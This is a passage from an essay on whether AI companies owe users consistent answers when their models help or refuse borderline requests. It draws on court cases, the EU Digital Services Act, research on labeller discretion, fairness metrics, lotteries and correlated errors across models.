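Suppose Ruth and Daniel had submitted identical applications to a town council for permission to film in the park, and the council approved hers but rejected his. Daniel could ask a court to review the decision, and the council would need a good reason for the difference. If an AI company's model refuses to write him a page of a novel, he generally can't ask a court to review the refusal. Whether he should have some equivalent depends on why the law requires public bodies to be consistent and how much consistency it requires, which is less than the maxim "treat like cases alike" suggests.

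### What English law asks of public bodies

In 2008, the UK's Office of Fair Trading found that 13 companies had broken competition law. Several settled early, admitting what they had done in return for much smaller penalties. When one of these, TM Retail, asked about appeals, the Office assured it that it would benefit from any other company's successful appeal even if it didn't appeal itself. Six of the 13 companies later appealed and won, so the Office repaid TM Retail's penalty. It refused to repay the tobacco company Gallaher and the supermarket chain Somerfield, which had also settled and hadn't appealed. They argued that a public authority had to treat everyone it was investigating equally.

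The Court of Appeal agreed with the companies, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision in *Gallaher Group Ltd and others v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The New Law Journal (2018) quotes Lord Carnwath, who gave the lead judgment, as saying that domestic law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law". Consistency is generally desirable, but it isn't an absolute rule. The Office had promised the companies equal treatment, which gave them a legitimate expectation of it. But that expectation didn't determine what should happen if the Office failed to meet it, and it wasn't enough on its own to get the companies' money back.

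The justices thought the Office had a good reason for treating the companies differently. TM Retail had relied on the assurance, and if the Office had gone back on it, a tribunal would probably have let the company appeal late. Gallaher and Somerfield had known that others might appeal successfully and had taken the risk. Lord Sumption added that the Office's mistake was giving the assurance to TM Retail, not failing to give it to the others. This is close to Perry's objection to the strong principle, since one party's windfall didn't oblige the Office to give the others one too. Lord Briggs thought that when an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating people less equally, it may decide whether to do so, as long as it decides lawfully and rationally.

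That condition gives Daniel some protection against the council. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, Lord Sumption described the common law principle of equality as usually just an application of the existing requirement that public authorities act rationally. If a clerk had tossed a coin to decide between two identical applications, the council would struggle to show that it had acted rationally. It couldn't rely on *Gallaher*, because the Office in that case could explain why it had treated TM Retail differently.

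The Court also approved Lord Hoffmann's remark, in an earlier appeal from Mauritius, that treating like cases alike is "a general axiom of rational behaviour". Walker, in *Treating Like Cases Alike and Unlike Cases Differently*, compares people who keep repeating this to saloon-bar philosophers who quote Arthur Clough's satirical couplet about not striving "officiously to keep alive" as a serious authority on assisted suicide. Hoffmann, unlike Clough, was serious, but his axiom does not determine which cases are alike.

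### Explanations and vague laws in the United States

American courts put more weight on explanation. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew the licence of a small Florida radio station whose owners had taken part in rigging television quiz shows. It had renewed the licences of NBC, which had broadcast the shows. A federal appeals court sent the case back and held that the Commission had to explain the different treatment. The Commission had to show why the factual differences between the station and NBC mattered to the purposes of the law it was applying, not just list them.

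The court enforced a duty to give reasons and did not order the Commission to renew the licence. An agency can meet that duty while still treating two parties differently. If an AI company had the same duty, it could easily give reasons for treating Ruth, who asked for a page, differently from a user who asked for a whole chapter, but not for treating her differently from Daniel, whose request was the same as hers.

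Under a separate American doctrine, courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague, partly because people can't tell what they forbid and partly because the police can enforce them however they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required people wandering the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification when asked. The police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about fifteen times in less than two years. The Court struck the law down because it set no standard for what a person had to show, so each officer could decide whether Lawson had satisfied it.

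The word "substantial" gives an AI model a similar freedom. But courts apply the doctrine most strictly to laws that threaten punishment, and they tolerate much more vagueness elsewhere. Copyright statutes use the word "substantial", and judges have applied it for generations. The Court's reasoning about blame in *Kolender* does seem to carry over. It faulted the legislature for leaving the decision to whichever officer Lawson happened to meet, so by analogy a complaint about a vague behaviour rule should be directed at the company that wrote it.

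### Why a private company might owe less

A bookshop can stop selling a novel it sold the day before, and a newspaper can print one reader's letter and reject another that is equally good. Neither owes the disappointed person an explanation. Discrimination law limits this freedom where race, sex and similar characteristics are concerned, but otherwise a business can mostly be as inconsistent as its customers will tolerate.

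*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that governments often have a legal duty to act on good reasons because they have a monopoly on certain highly consequential decisions. For example, nobody can take a rejected planning application to a rival council. Companies have no general duty of this kind, and in theory competition drives out those that make bad decisions.

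Competition helps Daniel at the moment. Models from different companies differ widely in what they refuse, as Weidener and colleagues found with questions about protein design. If refusals of copyright requests vary even a fraction as much, he can probably get his passage from another company's model in a few minutes. A duty to explain every difference would also be expensive for a company that answers millions of people a day, and the simplest way to comply might be to refuse more requests.

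Officials also hold their powers on behalf of the public, including the people they decide against, so an official who decides on a whim misuses something that isn't hers. A company, by contrast, owns its computers. This is probably the deepest reason the law treats the two differently. Competition has little to do with it, since even a company with no rivals wouldn't hold its model in trust for Daniel.

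### Power, dependence and published rules

The textbook chapter argues, however, that anyone who makes decisions has some burden of justification when enough is at stake. For example, people would not put up with a lender that decided applications by tossing a coin, even though applicants could try another lender. The chapter explains this by the importance of the decision and by respect for the people it affects. It also argues that the more power a company has over people, the more it needs them to accept its use of that power as legitimate.

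Neither argument gives much support for a duty to a reader who wants three hundred words of fiction, but both would give more support for a duty to a nurse who needs to know quickly how much of a painkiller is dangerous. If that information is a borderline case under the company's rule, an unexplained refusal could seriously harm her patient. A duty based on stakes would therefore cover only some boundary decisions, whereas a court has to apply the law evenly in small claims as well as large ones.

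Market power is harder to judge. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature alone has 159.1 million users in the EU. But monopoly supports a duty because it removes the alternatives, and a service can have many users who could easily leave. People would also have no alternative if several companies' models all refused them, which is what worried Creel and Hellman in hiring.

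Some users already have no real choice. A teacher whose school pays for one assistant and blocks the rest can't use a competitor's. A small firm can't simply switch models if rebuilding its product would take months. The school or the firm made that choice, but the AI company knows such customers exist and earns money from them. Dependence seems a better ground for the duty than market share, because it concerns whether the person the model refused could have gone elsewhere.

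A company can also create a duty by making a promise, as Creel and Hellman tentatively allowed for advertised criteria. A published rule avoids the circularity that Marmor found in arguments from expectation, because users can base their expectations on the company's own words.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI comes closer to a promise in its 2025 *Model Spec*, whose section on upholding fairness asks the model to treat similar cases similarly. A user who read that could reasonably expect the model not to help one person and refuse another who typed the same words.

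But it is an instruction to the model, and OpenAI doesn't offer it to users as a term of their contract. Even if it did bind OpenAI, *Gallaher* suggests that little might follow. The Office of Fair Trading won that case even though it had committed itself to "equal treatment principles" in a speaking note for its discussions with the companies involved.

By contrast, Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says in the version published in January 2026 that the company generally prefers cultivating good judgment to relying on clear rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Hart gave the same reason for leaving some questions open. The constitution acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. By preferring judgment, Anthropic accepts some loss of predictability, so it can hardly be promising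 Daniel the same answer that Ruth got.

A company that promises judgment still commits itself to decisions for which someone could give a reason. Claude exercises the judgment that Anthropic described if it refuses the nurse because her situation differs from another user's, but not if it refuses her because the random draw went the other way. In the second case, she could fairly say that the document had led her to expect a reason.

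### Whether the EU's Digital Services Act applies

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines, is probably the closest thing to a legal duty of even-handedness on private services. The Act requires services to state in their terms what restrictions they place on information that users provide, and Article 14(4) requires them to apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention treating like cases alike, but it is hard to see how a service could apply a restriction objectively while enforcing it against some users at random.

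It wasn't obvious that an AI assistant is an intermediary, since a chatbot writes its own text and doesn't just pass on other people's. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service can meet that definition even when it synthesises an answer instead of returning a list of links.

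On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the category for search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls it a first for an AI chatbot. The designation adds duties that apply from January 2027, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights and submitting to independent audits. Article 14(4) applies to intermediary services of any size, so it doesn't depend on the designation. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT was already subject to the Act's general rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine date this to 2024, when the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, began treating it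 as a search engine.

Article 14(4) seems to apply to at least one AI assistant today, but perhaps only to part of it. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) reads the designation as covering the search function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more cautious. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions, and that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to the search engine. It is still unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function itself.

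On Stan's reading, the Act would cover the service Daniel was using if the model looked for the passage on the web, but might not if the model tried to recite it from memory. Daniel can't easily tell which it did. Even if it searched the web, Article 14(4) may not help him, because it concerns restrictions on information that users provide, such as a post that a social network deletes. Daniel provided a short question, which nobody removed, and he wanted text from the model. A regulator could perhaps treat his question as the restricted information, but that would stretch the wording. The Article would fit better if he had uploaded a chapter of his own and the service had blocked it.

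### Models as judges

If the law binds AI companies only in limited ways, the case for a wider duty has to rest on a similarity between what models do and what courts do. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the two are closely similar. A model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt, as a judge finds patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case. On this view, the training data is the model's precedent, and the model's answer is "a kind of holding" (a holding is what a court decides in a case).

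Earlier decisions often support more than one result, so the judge must choose by appealing to values such as justice or good policy. In Caputo's account, alignment (the work of getting models to act on human values) guides models' choices in the same way. Law and alignment therefore both face the problem of binding powerful decision-makers in situations that nobody foresaw. Caputo concludes that models are acting like judges and not merely assisting them.

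The point about unforeseen situations is persuasive, and is familiar from Hart's discussion of the electric toy car. The comparison with precedent is less convincing for Ruth and Daniel. When a court decides Ruth's case, it gives reasons, and Daniel's lawyer can cite the decision. The model's answer to Ruth isn't in Daniel's conversation, and it doesn't change the model unless the company later trains on it. Training data shapes the model's answers much as a judge's education shapes her decisions, but the like-cases principle concerns how she treats one litigant compared with the last.

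Caputo mentions sampling in a footnote, as a source of something like creativity. No legal system adds randomness to its judgments for that reason.

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) describes how precedent gradually clarifies a vague word. Once courts have held that bicycles may enter the park and motorcycles may not, people can make a decent guess about mopeds. A rule for models doesn't become clearer in this way unless someone records boundary decisions and feeds them back. Without that, the word "substantial" may be no clearer to the model or its users after a million answers about novels than it was at the start.

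### The people who label training data

Companies commonly train a model by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. These labellers, whom users never meet, may be the closest thing to judges in this process. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the labellers' freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges.

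Labellers and judges both have to apply broad principles to cases that the principles' writers didn't anticipate, balance consistency against flexibility, and choose between principles that conflict. But a judge makes a few decisions with obvious consequences, while labellers make a great many that each seem minor, and nobody reviews most of them. A labeller's choices also pass through several stages of training, which may change them, before they affect anyone. A bad precedent spreads slowly enough for other courts to correct it, whereas a company can deploy a badly trained model to millions of people at once.

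To measure the discretion, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which of two responses, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful". They then sorted the pairs of responses into three groups. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if they favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. The researchers count a labeller's discretion as arbitrary when it goes against a consensus, and they measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs where this happens.

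They applied this to the harmlessness part of a dataset from Anthropic and to a safety dataset from Peking University. They also tested reward models, which companies train on human labels to score responses automatically, and asked several language models to choose between the responses.

| Who chose | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, Peking data |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 28.9% | 14.4% |
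| Reward models (three per dataset) | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (two versions) | 66.1–67.3% | 48.2–50.3% |
| Mistral 7B (two versions) | 8.0–9.1% | 58.7–60.1% |

Buyl and colleagues point out that GPT-4o does so well because it also judged what the principles favoured. The Peking labellers also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and went against the consensus 20.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 14.0 per cent on safety.

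"Arbitrary" is a strong word for what the human figures show. Hart's official who decides by caprice has a rule to apply, but the labellers mostly had none. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and the researchers chose the 21 principles afterwards. A consensus can also consist of a single principle favouring one of the two responses while the other twenty favour neither, so a labeller who thought something else mattered more would count as arbitrary.

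The measure also doesn't test whether labellers treated like cases alike. A labeller who always preferred the crueller response would be consistent but score very badly. To find inconsistency, researchers would need to show the same pair of responses to one labeller twice, or to several labellers.

The results for conflicting principles are more informative about discretion. Conflicts made up 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. In the Anthropic data, labellers tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and to decide against helpfulness and free speech, but no principle won every time. Buyl and colleagues used these wins to rank the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, and then measured the share of pairs of principles that another labeller would rank in the opposite order. Identical rankings score 0 per cent, reversed rankings score 100 per cent,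 and two random rankings would score about 50 per cent.

On the Anthropic data, reward models trained on the human labels differed from the humans by 14.3 and 20.5 per cent. GPT-4o differed by 35.1 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 36.6 and DeepSeek-V3 by 52.8. A version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained with one of these reward models differed by 71.2 per cent, more than a random order would. A reward model can therefore match labellers' priorities fairly well while the language model trained with it does not, so a company can't assume that consistent labels will produce a consistent model.

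Divided labels can nevertheless contribute to noise, and the standard equations show how. A reward model gives refusing a score $r_R$ and helping a score $r_H$, and it learns the scores from the share of labellers who preferred refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_R-r_H)}}$$

If there were only these two possible replies, training would multiply the model's odds of refusing by $e^{(r_R-r_H)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose 73 per cent of labellers preferred refusing requests like Daniel's. The scores then differ by 1, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that began at 50:50 would end up refusing 88 per cent of the time. If the labellers were evenly split, the scores would be equal, and training would leave Ruth and Daniel with whatever refusal probability the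 model had before anyone considered the question.

### Who would bear the duty

Courts publish their decisions, so a judge can look up what other judges have done. The model that answers Daniel has his conversation, its instructions and its parameters, none of which record what another run of the same model told Ruth. Some services let a model draw on a user's own earlier conversations, but not on a stranger's. The model therefore couldn't comply with a like-cases principle that required it to give Daniel what Ruth got. In Thomsen's terms, it could repeatedly breach the objective version of the principle without ever breaching the subjective one.

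A duty on the model would have to be one it can carry out within a single conversation, such as ignoring a surname or asking about a fact that would make a difference. Anthropic's constitution suggests a more ambitious approach, in which the model imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asks which response would be best as a policy for all of them. This should make decisions more alike, since the model considers the same range of people each time. But it can't guarantee consistency, because two policies are acceptable in a borderline case, and the model may choose to help everyone in one run and to refuse everyone in the next.

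The company is in a better position than its model to meet this duty. It wrote the rule, chose the labellers and set the temperature. It can send the model the same request a thousand times and count the refusals, and, within its privacy commitments, it can compare the responses real users got. Public law also places its duties on the institution. Gallaher and Somerfield complained about the Office of Fair Trading, not about whichever official had answered TM Retail. The textbook chapter warns that software tends to disperse accountability, because a decision can seem to have been made by no one. Putting the duty on the model would make that worse, since a model can't compensate anybody or change its own settings.

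On these grounds, a company could owe users something less than identical answers. Under *Melody Music*, it would have to explain differences in its answers that it can't attribute to the requests, though under *Gallaher* it could defend many of them. It might also limit the duty by telling users that the service may answer the same question differently. The companies in *Gallaher* lost partly because they had known the risk they were taking, and a user who knows that answers may vary has less to rely on. The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't cover this, because it suggests that an answer may be wrong, not that another user may get a different one.

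The company's duty also couldn't cover every difference that users notice, because other businesses write system prompts for their own apps. A school might tell its assistant never to quote from novels. If a pupil there couldn't get the passage, he would have no comparative complaint against the developer just because Ruth got it elsewhere, since the school made the rule. He could ask the school to apply the rule to his classmates too.

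## Can random decisions be fairer than uniform ones?

A company that wants to treat Ruth and Daniel equally could give them the same answer or the same chance of getting the passage. If they type the same words under the same settings, sampling already gives them the same chance. Daniel objects to the outcome, but if equal chances are enough for fairness, he has no valid complaint, and a model that decides partly at random might be fairer than one that draws a hard line.

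### Similar people, similar chances

Computer scientists have a formal condition for fairness in chances. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a university or a bank that sorts people into categories, and they want it to treat similar people similarly. Their classifier gives each person a probability for every possible outcome and then draws one outcome at random. For any two people x and y, it must satisfy

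$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ stands for x's probabilities, and $d(x, y)$ is the distance between the two people, meaning how much they differ in ways that matter for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. $D$ is the distance between their probabilities. One way to measure it is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all outcomes and halves the result:

$$D_{tv}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

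If the only outcomes are help and refusal, this is the difference between the two refusal probabilities. Two requests at a distance of 0.1 may therefore have refusal probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, but not 0.4 and 0.6. If a company decides that "quote" and "reproduce" mean the same thing, the distance is zero and the model must refuse both equally often. Identical requests are also at distance zero, so Ruth can get the passage and Daniel can be refused without violating the condition.

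The condition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between people. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to discussion, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it. The measure expresses as a number the criterion that Hart said the like-cases precept needs.

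The condition is also easy to meet with a bad policy. A model meets it by refusing everybody, or by deciding every case with a coin toss at the same odds. Dwork and colleagues therefore assign a loss to each possible decision and look for the policy with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests that a measure based on ratios of probabilities might work better than total variation. For boundary decisions, this would have the odd effect that a model with any chance of refusing the whole novel would also need some chance of refusing Miriam her one sentence, because even a refusal probability of 0.1 is infinitely many times larger than zero. Total variation avoids this by letting a model be certain about clear cases.

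### Eleven requests

Suppose eleven users ask for excerpts from the novel, the first for 50 words, the second for 100, and so on up to 550. Let the distance between two requests be the difference in length divided by 500, so that neighbours are 0.1 apart. A ramp policy raises the refusal probability in steps of 0.1, from 0 for the shortest request to 1 for the longest. A cut-off policy always helps with up to 300 words and refuses anything longer. If the model makes a separate draw for each user, neighbours with refusal probabilities p and q have a discordance of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

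| Words | Ramp: refusal probability | Ramp: discordance, same request | Ramp: discordance, next request | Cut-off: refusal probability | Cut-off: discordance, next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
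| 350 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 450 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 550 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | – |

The ramp meets the condition for every pair of requests. Neighbours have almost the same chance of refusal, but they get different answers 34 per cent of the time on average, and two users who ask for the same length get different answers 30 per cent of the time. The cut-off always gives identical requests the same answer, and it gives different answers to only one of the ten pairs of neighbours. For that pair, it always grants 300 words and always refuses 350, so the chances of refusal differ by 1, where the condition allows 0.1.

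Both policies produce nearly the same amount of unequal treatment. If many users make these requests and each length is equally common, two users picked at random get different answers about half the time under either policy, because that figure depends only on the overall refusal rate. But users who get different answers under the cut-off always asked for different lengths, while under the ramp some of them asked for exactly the same length. This gives anyone who cares about outcomes a reason to prefer the cut-off.

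If the company is sure that 300 words is the right limit, the ramp wrongly refuses 1.5 of the six shorter requests on average and wrongly helps with one of the five longer ones, whereas the cut-off makes no mistakes. No policy that meets the condition does better than the ramp if all mistakes are equally bad. If the company has no idea where the limit should be, it can't call these decisions mistakes, and the ramp may reflect its uncertainty better than the cut-off does.

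The company could give each user the same chances as on the ramp and still treat identical requests alike. It would draw one random number between 0 and 1 and refuse every request whose refusal probability on the ramp is above it. This would set a single cut-off for everybody, so neighbours would have only a 10 per cent chance of being separated. By contrast, a model that samples makes a new draw each time a user asks, so identical requests can get different answers. People who ask repeatedly also get more draws, so chances are equal only among people who ask equally often.

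### Broome on lotteries

The philosopher John Broome argued in "Fairness" (1990) that it is sometimes unfair not to hold a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains that his theory rests on claims. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she in particular have it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney. If a hospital simply gives the kidney to one of them, it overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser at least a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim.

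Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance, so he proposes a lottery that gives people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. The ramp follows the same reasoning, since under it, fifty extra words can't take a user from certain help to certain refusal.

Jain and colleagues cite Brad Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries. Hooker imagines one patient who will die without a medicine and another who will only lose a finger. If the second patient won the lottery, he says, "a great unfairness would occur". Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving part of the supply directly to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery for the rest among people near the borderline. Other critics object that nobody can calculate how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues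 reply that every method of allocation faces similar uncertainty.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Broome gives no argument for weighted lotteries beyond calling the alternative implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if the fairest chances lie between 0 and 1, a lottery may be further from them than a fixed decision. If the fair refusal probability for some request were 0.1, a model that always helped would be off by 0.1, and one that tossed a coin to decide would be off by 0.4.

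The bigger difficulty in applying Broome's argument to Ruth and Daniel is that it concerns scarce goods. A hospital holds a lottery because two patients can't share one kidney, so the most it can give both is a chance at it. The company can give both users the passage, so it doesn't need a lottery. Jain and colleagues also limit their case for randomization to scarce resources.

Broome's theory even seems to count against random refusals. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same quantity of a good, even if they get "none at all". On this view, it is perfectly fair to help both Ruth and Daniel or to refuse both. A lottery that helps only one of them is less fair than either. (This assumes that they have claims, which is doubtful when the rule permits the company to refuse.)

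The same view makes it perfectly fair to refuse everyone for no reason, so it faces the levelling-down objection. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticizes Broome for making fairness depend only on how far people's claims are satisfied relative to each other, not on whether they are satisfied at all. If Saunders is right, fairness could favour helping both users over refusing both.

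Answers could be scarce if the harm depended on how many people received them. Suppose the novelist would lose nothing if a thousand people had her opening page but would lose sales if a million did. The company could then give out only a limited number of copies, and a lottery would be a reasonable way to choose who got them. A lottery wouldn't work for instructions for making a poison, because one recipient could pass them on to everyone else.

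### Chosen lotteries and leftover chance

Even if a lottery were fair, ordinary sampling might not count as one. Jain and colleagues consider leaving decisions to people as a similar shortcut, since judges often disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. They reject it because human inconsistency doesn't distribute outcomes according to the strength of people's claims, and social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalized groups.

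Sampling has the same defect, since normally nobody chose the refusal probability. It might be 0.5 for 300 words and 0.2 for 350, or rise when the user's spelling is poor. In a deliberate lottery, someone chooses the odds for a reason and makes sure nothing else affects them. A company could do this with a separate program that draws a random number for each borderline request and, depending on the result, has the model answer or refuse. It could also publish the odds, so Daniel would know he had lost a draw with the same odds as Ruth's.

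Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because guilt doesn't depend on how a defendant compares with others, so a court must judge each case on its own. Miriam's request is similar. The model ought to give her the sentence she asked for, so a lottery could only add a chance that she doesn't get it.

### Exclusion at scale

Creel and Hellman think that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody, but that this changes when many employers use the same software. In their example, the training data include only a few graduates of one college, all of whom happened to be poor employees, so the software may learn to reject that college's graduates. If one employer uses the software, a good applicant from the college can look for work elsewhere, but if every employer does, she may be shut out of her profession. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs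 a justification, and that an arbitrary criterion can't supply one.

Creel and Hellman doubt that anyone can find and remove every arbitrary criterion, so they propose making decisions less uniform. They suggest training several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, and choosing one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of a thousand applicants are qualified. One model accepts nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another does equally well but misses Alice. If five employers all use the model that misses Alice, none of them will interview her. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all five miss her is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

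Hedden and Raghavan reply that randomization doesn't create more jobs. With three candidates and two vacancies, one person goes without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. They accept that this reply works only when one person's success means that another goes without. Film festivals, for example, could all give their best-actor awards to the same person, so fewer actors would win anything if the festivals shared a ranking.

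Answers from AI models are more like awards than jobs in this respect. Suppose five companies' models each refuse a tenth of borderline requests. If they all refuse the same tenth, 10 per cent of users can't get help anywhere. If their refusals are independent, only one user in 100,000 is refused by all five. Because answers aren't scarce, Broome's case for a lottery between Ruth and Daniel is weaker, but the case against having every company's model refuse the same requests is stronger.

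Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the problem with awards, since nobody would watch a second ceremony that always copied the first. Similarly, an AI company could attract users by helping people its rivals refuse, though it would have little reason to if it feared the same lawsuits as its rivals.

### Whether different systems fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it outcome homogenization when the same people get bad results from every system. They measure it by comparing how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

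$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people independently, all three will fail the same 0.1 per cent, and H will be 1. If that overlap is instead 2 per cent, H will be 20. In one experiment, researchers trained models on US census data for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. H was generally higher when the models learned from the same people's records than when each had its own sample. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and for images it lowered H compared with training each system from scratch.

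H was also usually higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a company that checks only for differences between groups could miss a person whom every system fails.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven datasets, each classified by three companies' systems. On one set of voice recordings, the systems' error rates were 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If the errors were independent, all three systems would have misclassified the same recording about 2.7 per cent of the time, but this happened 12.9 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may be due to recordings that are hard for any system to classify, which the comparison doesn't correct for. In a separate test on images of skin disease, dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than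 the models', so replacing software with people might not solve the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

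Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so part of the gap may be fair.

None of these studies measured refusals. Weidener and colleagues did compare them and found that they still differed widely between companies' models, but this could change. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests that training on human feedback may be making models more alike. If this training also makes their refusals more alike, users refused by one company's model will be less likely to get help from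 another's.

### Finding and correcting uniform errors

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when everyone uses a single algorithm. When firms use many algorithms, who gets a job depends on how the algorithms' rankings interact and on which firm hires first, so a bad result is harder to trace to its cause.

A similar point applies to randomness within one model. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of request that a model clearly should help with, including requests for a single sentence of a novel. One model always refuses two of these kinds and helps with the rest. Another refuses every kind 2 per cent of the time. Both wrongly refuse 2 per cent of requests, so a tester who sends each kind once will see about two refusals from either model. If the tester resends the refused requests, the random model will usually help, but the consistent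 one will refuse again, so engineers can look for the cause and check whether their repair worked.

But until someone fixes the consistent model, it will always refuse Miriam and everyone else who asks for a single sentence, while the random model will help nearly all of them. The case for uniform errors therefore depends on how quickly companies correct them.

Toups and colleagues studied systems that became more accurate between 2020 and 2022, and found that the improvements rarely reached cases that every system got wrong. Cases that both rival systems also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors these systems could have corrected, but only 10 per cent of those they did correct. In one dataset, Amazon's system for judging whether a review was positive corrected 303 errors, all in cases that at least one rival had already got right. This isn't a direct test of Hedden and Raghavan's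 claim, because the systems belonged to different companies, which weren't necessarily looking for shared failures. But it suggests that companies won't prioritise correcting an error just because their rivals make it too.

Some errors also stay hidden because nobody tries the alternative. A company whose model always refuses to quote 300 words will never learn whether quoting them would have hurt the novelist's sales. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, always taking the one that had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that didn't share information made this mistake less often. But a small amount of deliberate experimentation can also prevent it.

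Companies can answer both Daniel's complaint and Creel and Hellman's worry if each company is consistent but different companies draw the line in different places. One company's model might quote up to 200 words and another's up to 400. Each would treat Ruth and Daniel alike, and either of them could get 300 words from the second. This doesn't help a teacher whose school allows only the first company's model.

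## How can decisions be made more alike, and at what cost?

A company that wants Ruth and Daniel to get the same answer from its model can give the model better guidance or make its decisions less random. Reducing randomness is simpler, but it works worst on borderline requests, where answers vary most.

### Less randomness

Lowering the temperature makes decisions much more alike when the model clearly prefers one answer. Suppose again that the first token decides the outcome and that "Here" scores one point higher than "Sorry". The discordance between two identical requests is 0.39 at a temperature of 1 and 0.07 at 0.3. But if "Here" leads by only a tenth of a point, as it might for a borderline passage, the discordance at 0.3 is still 0.49. Eliminating the discordance requires a temperature of zero and deterministic software, which is probably somewhat slower.

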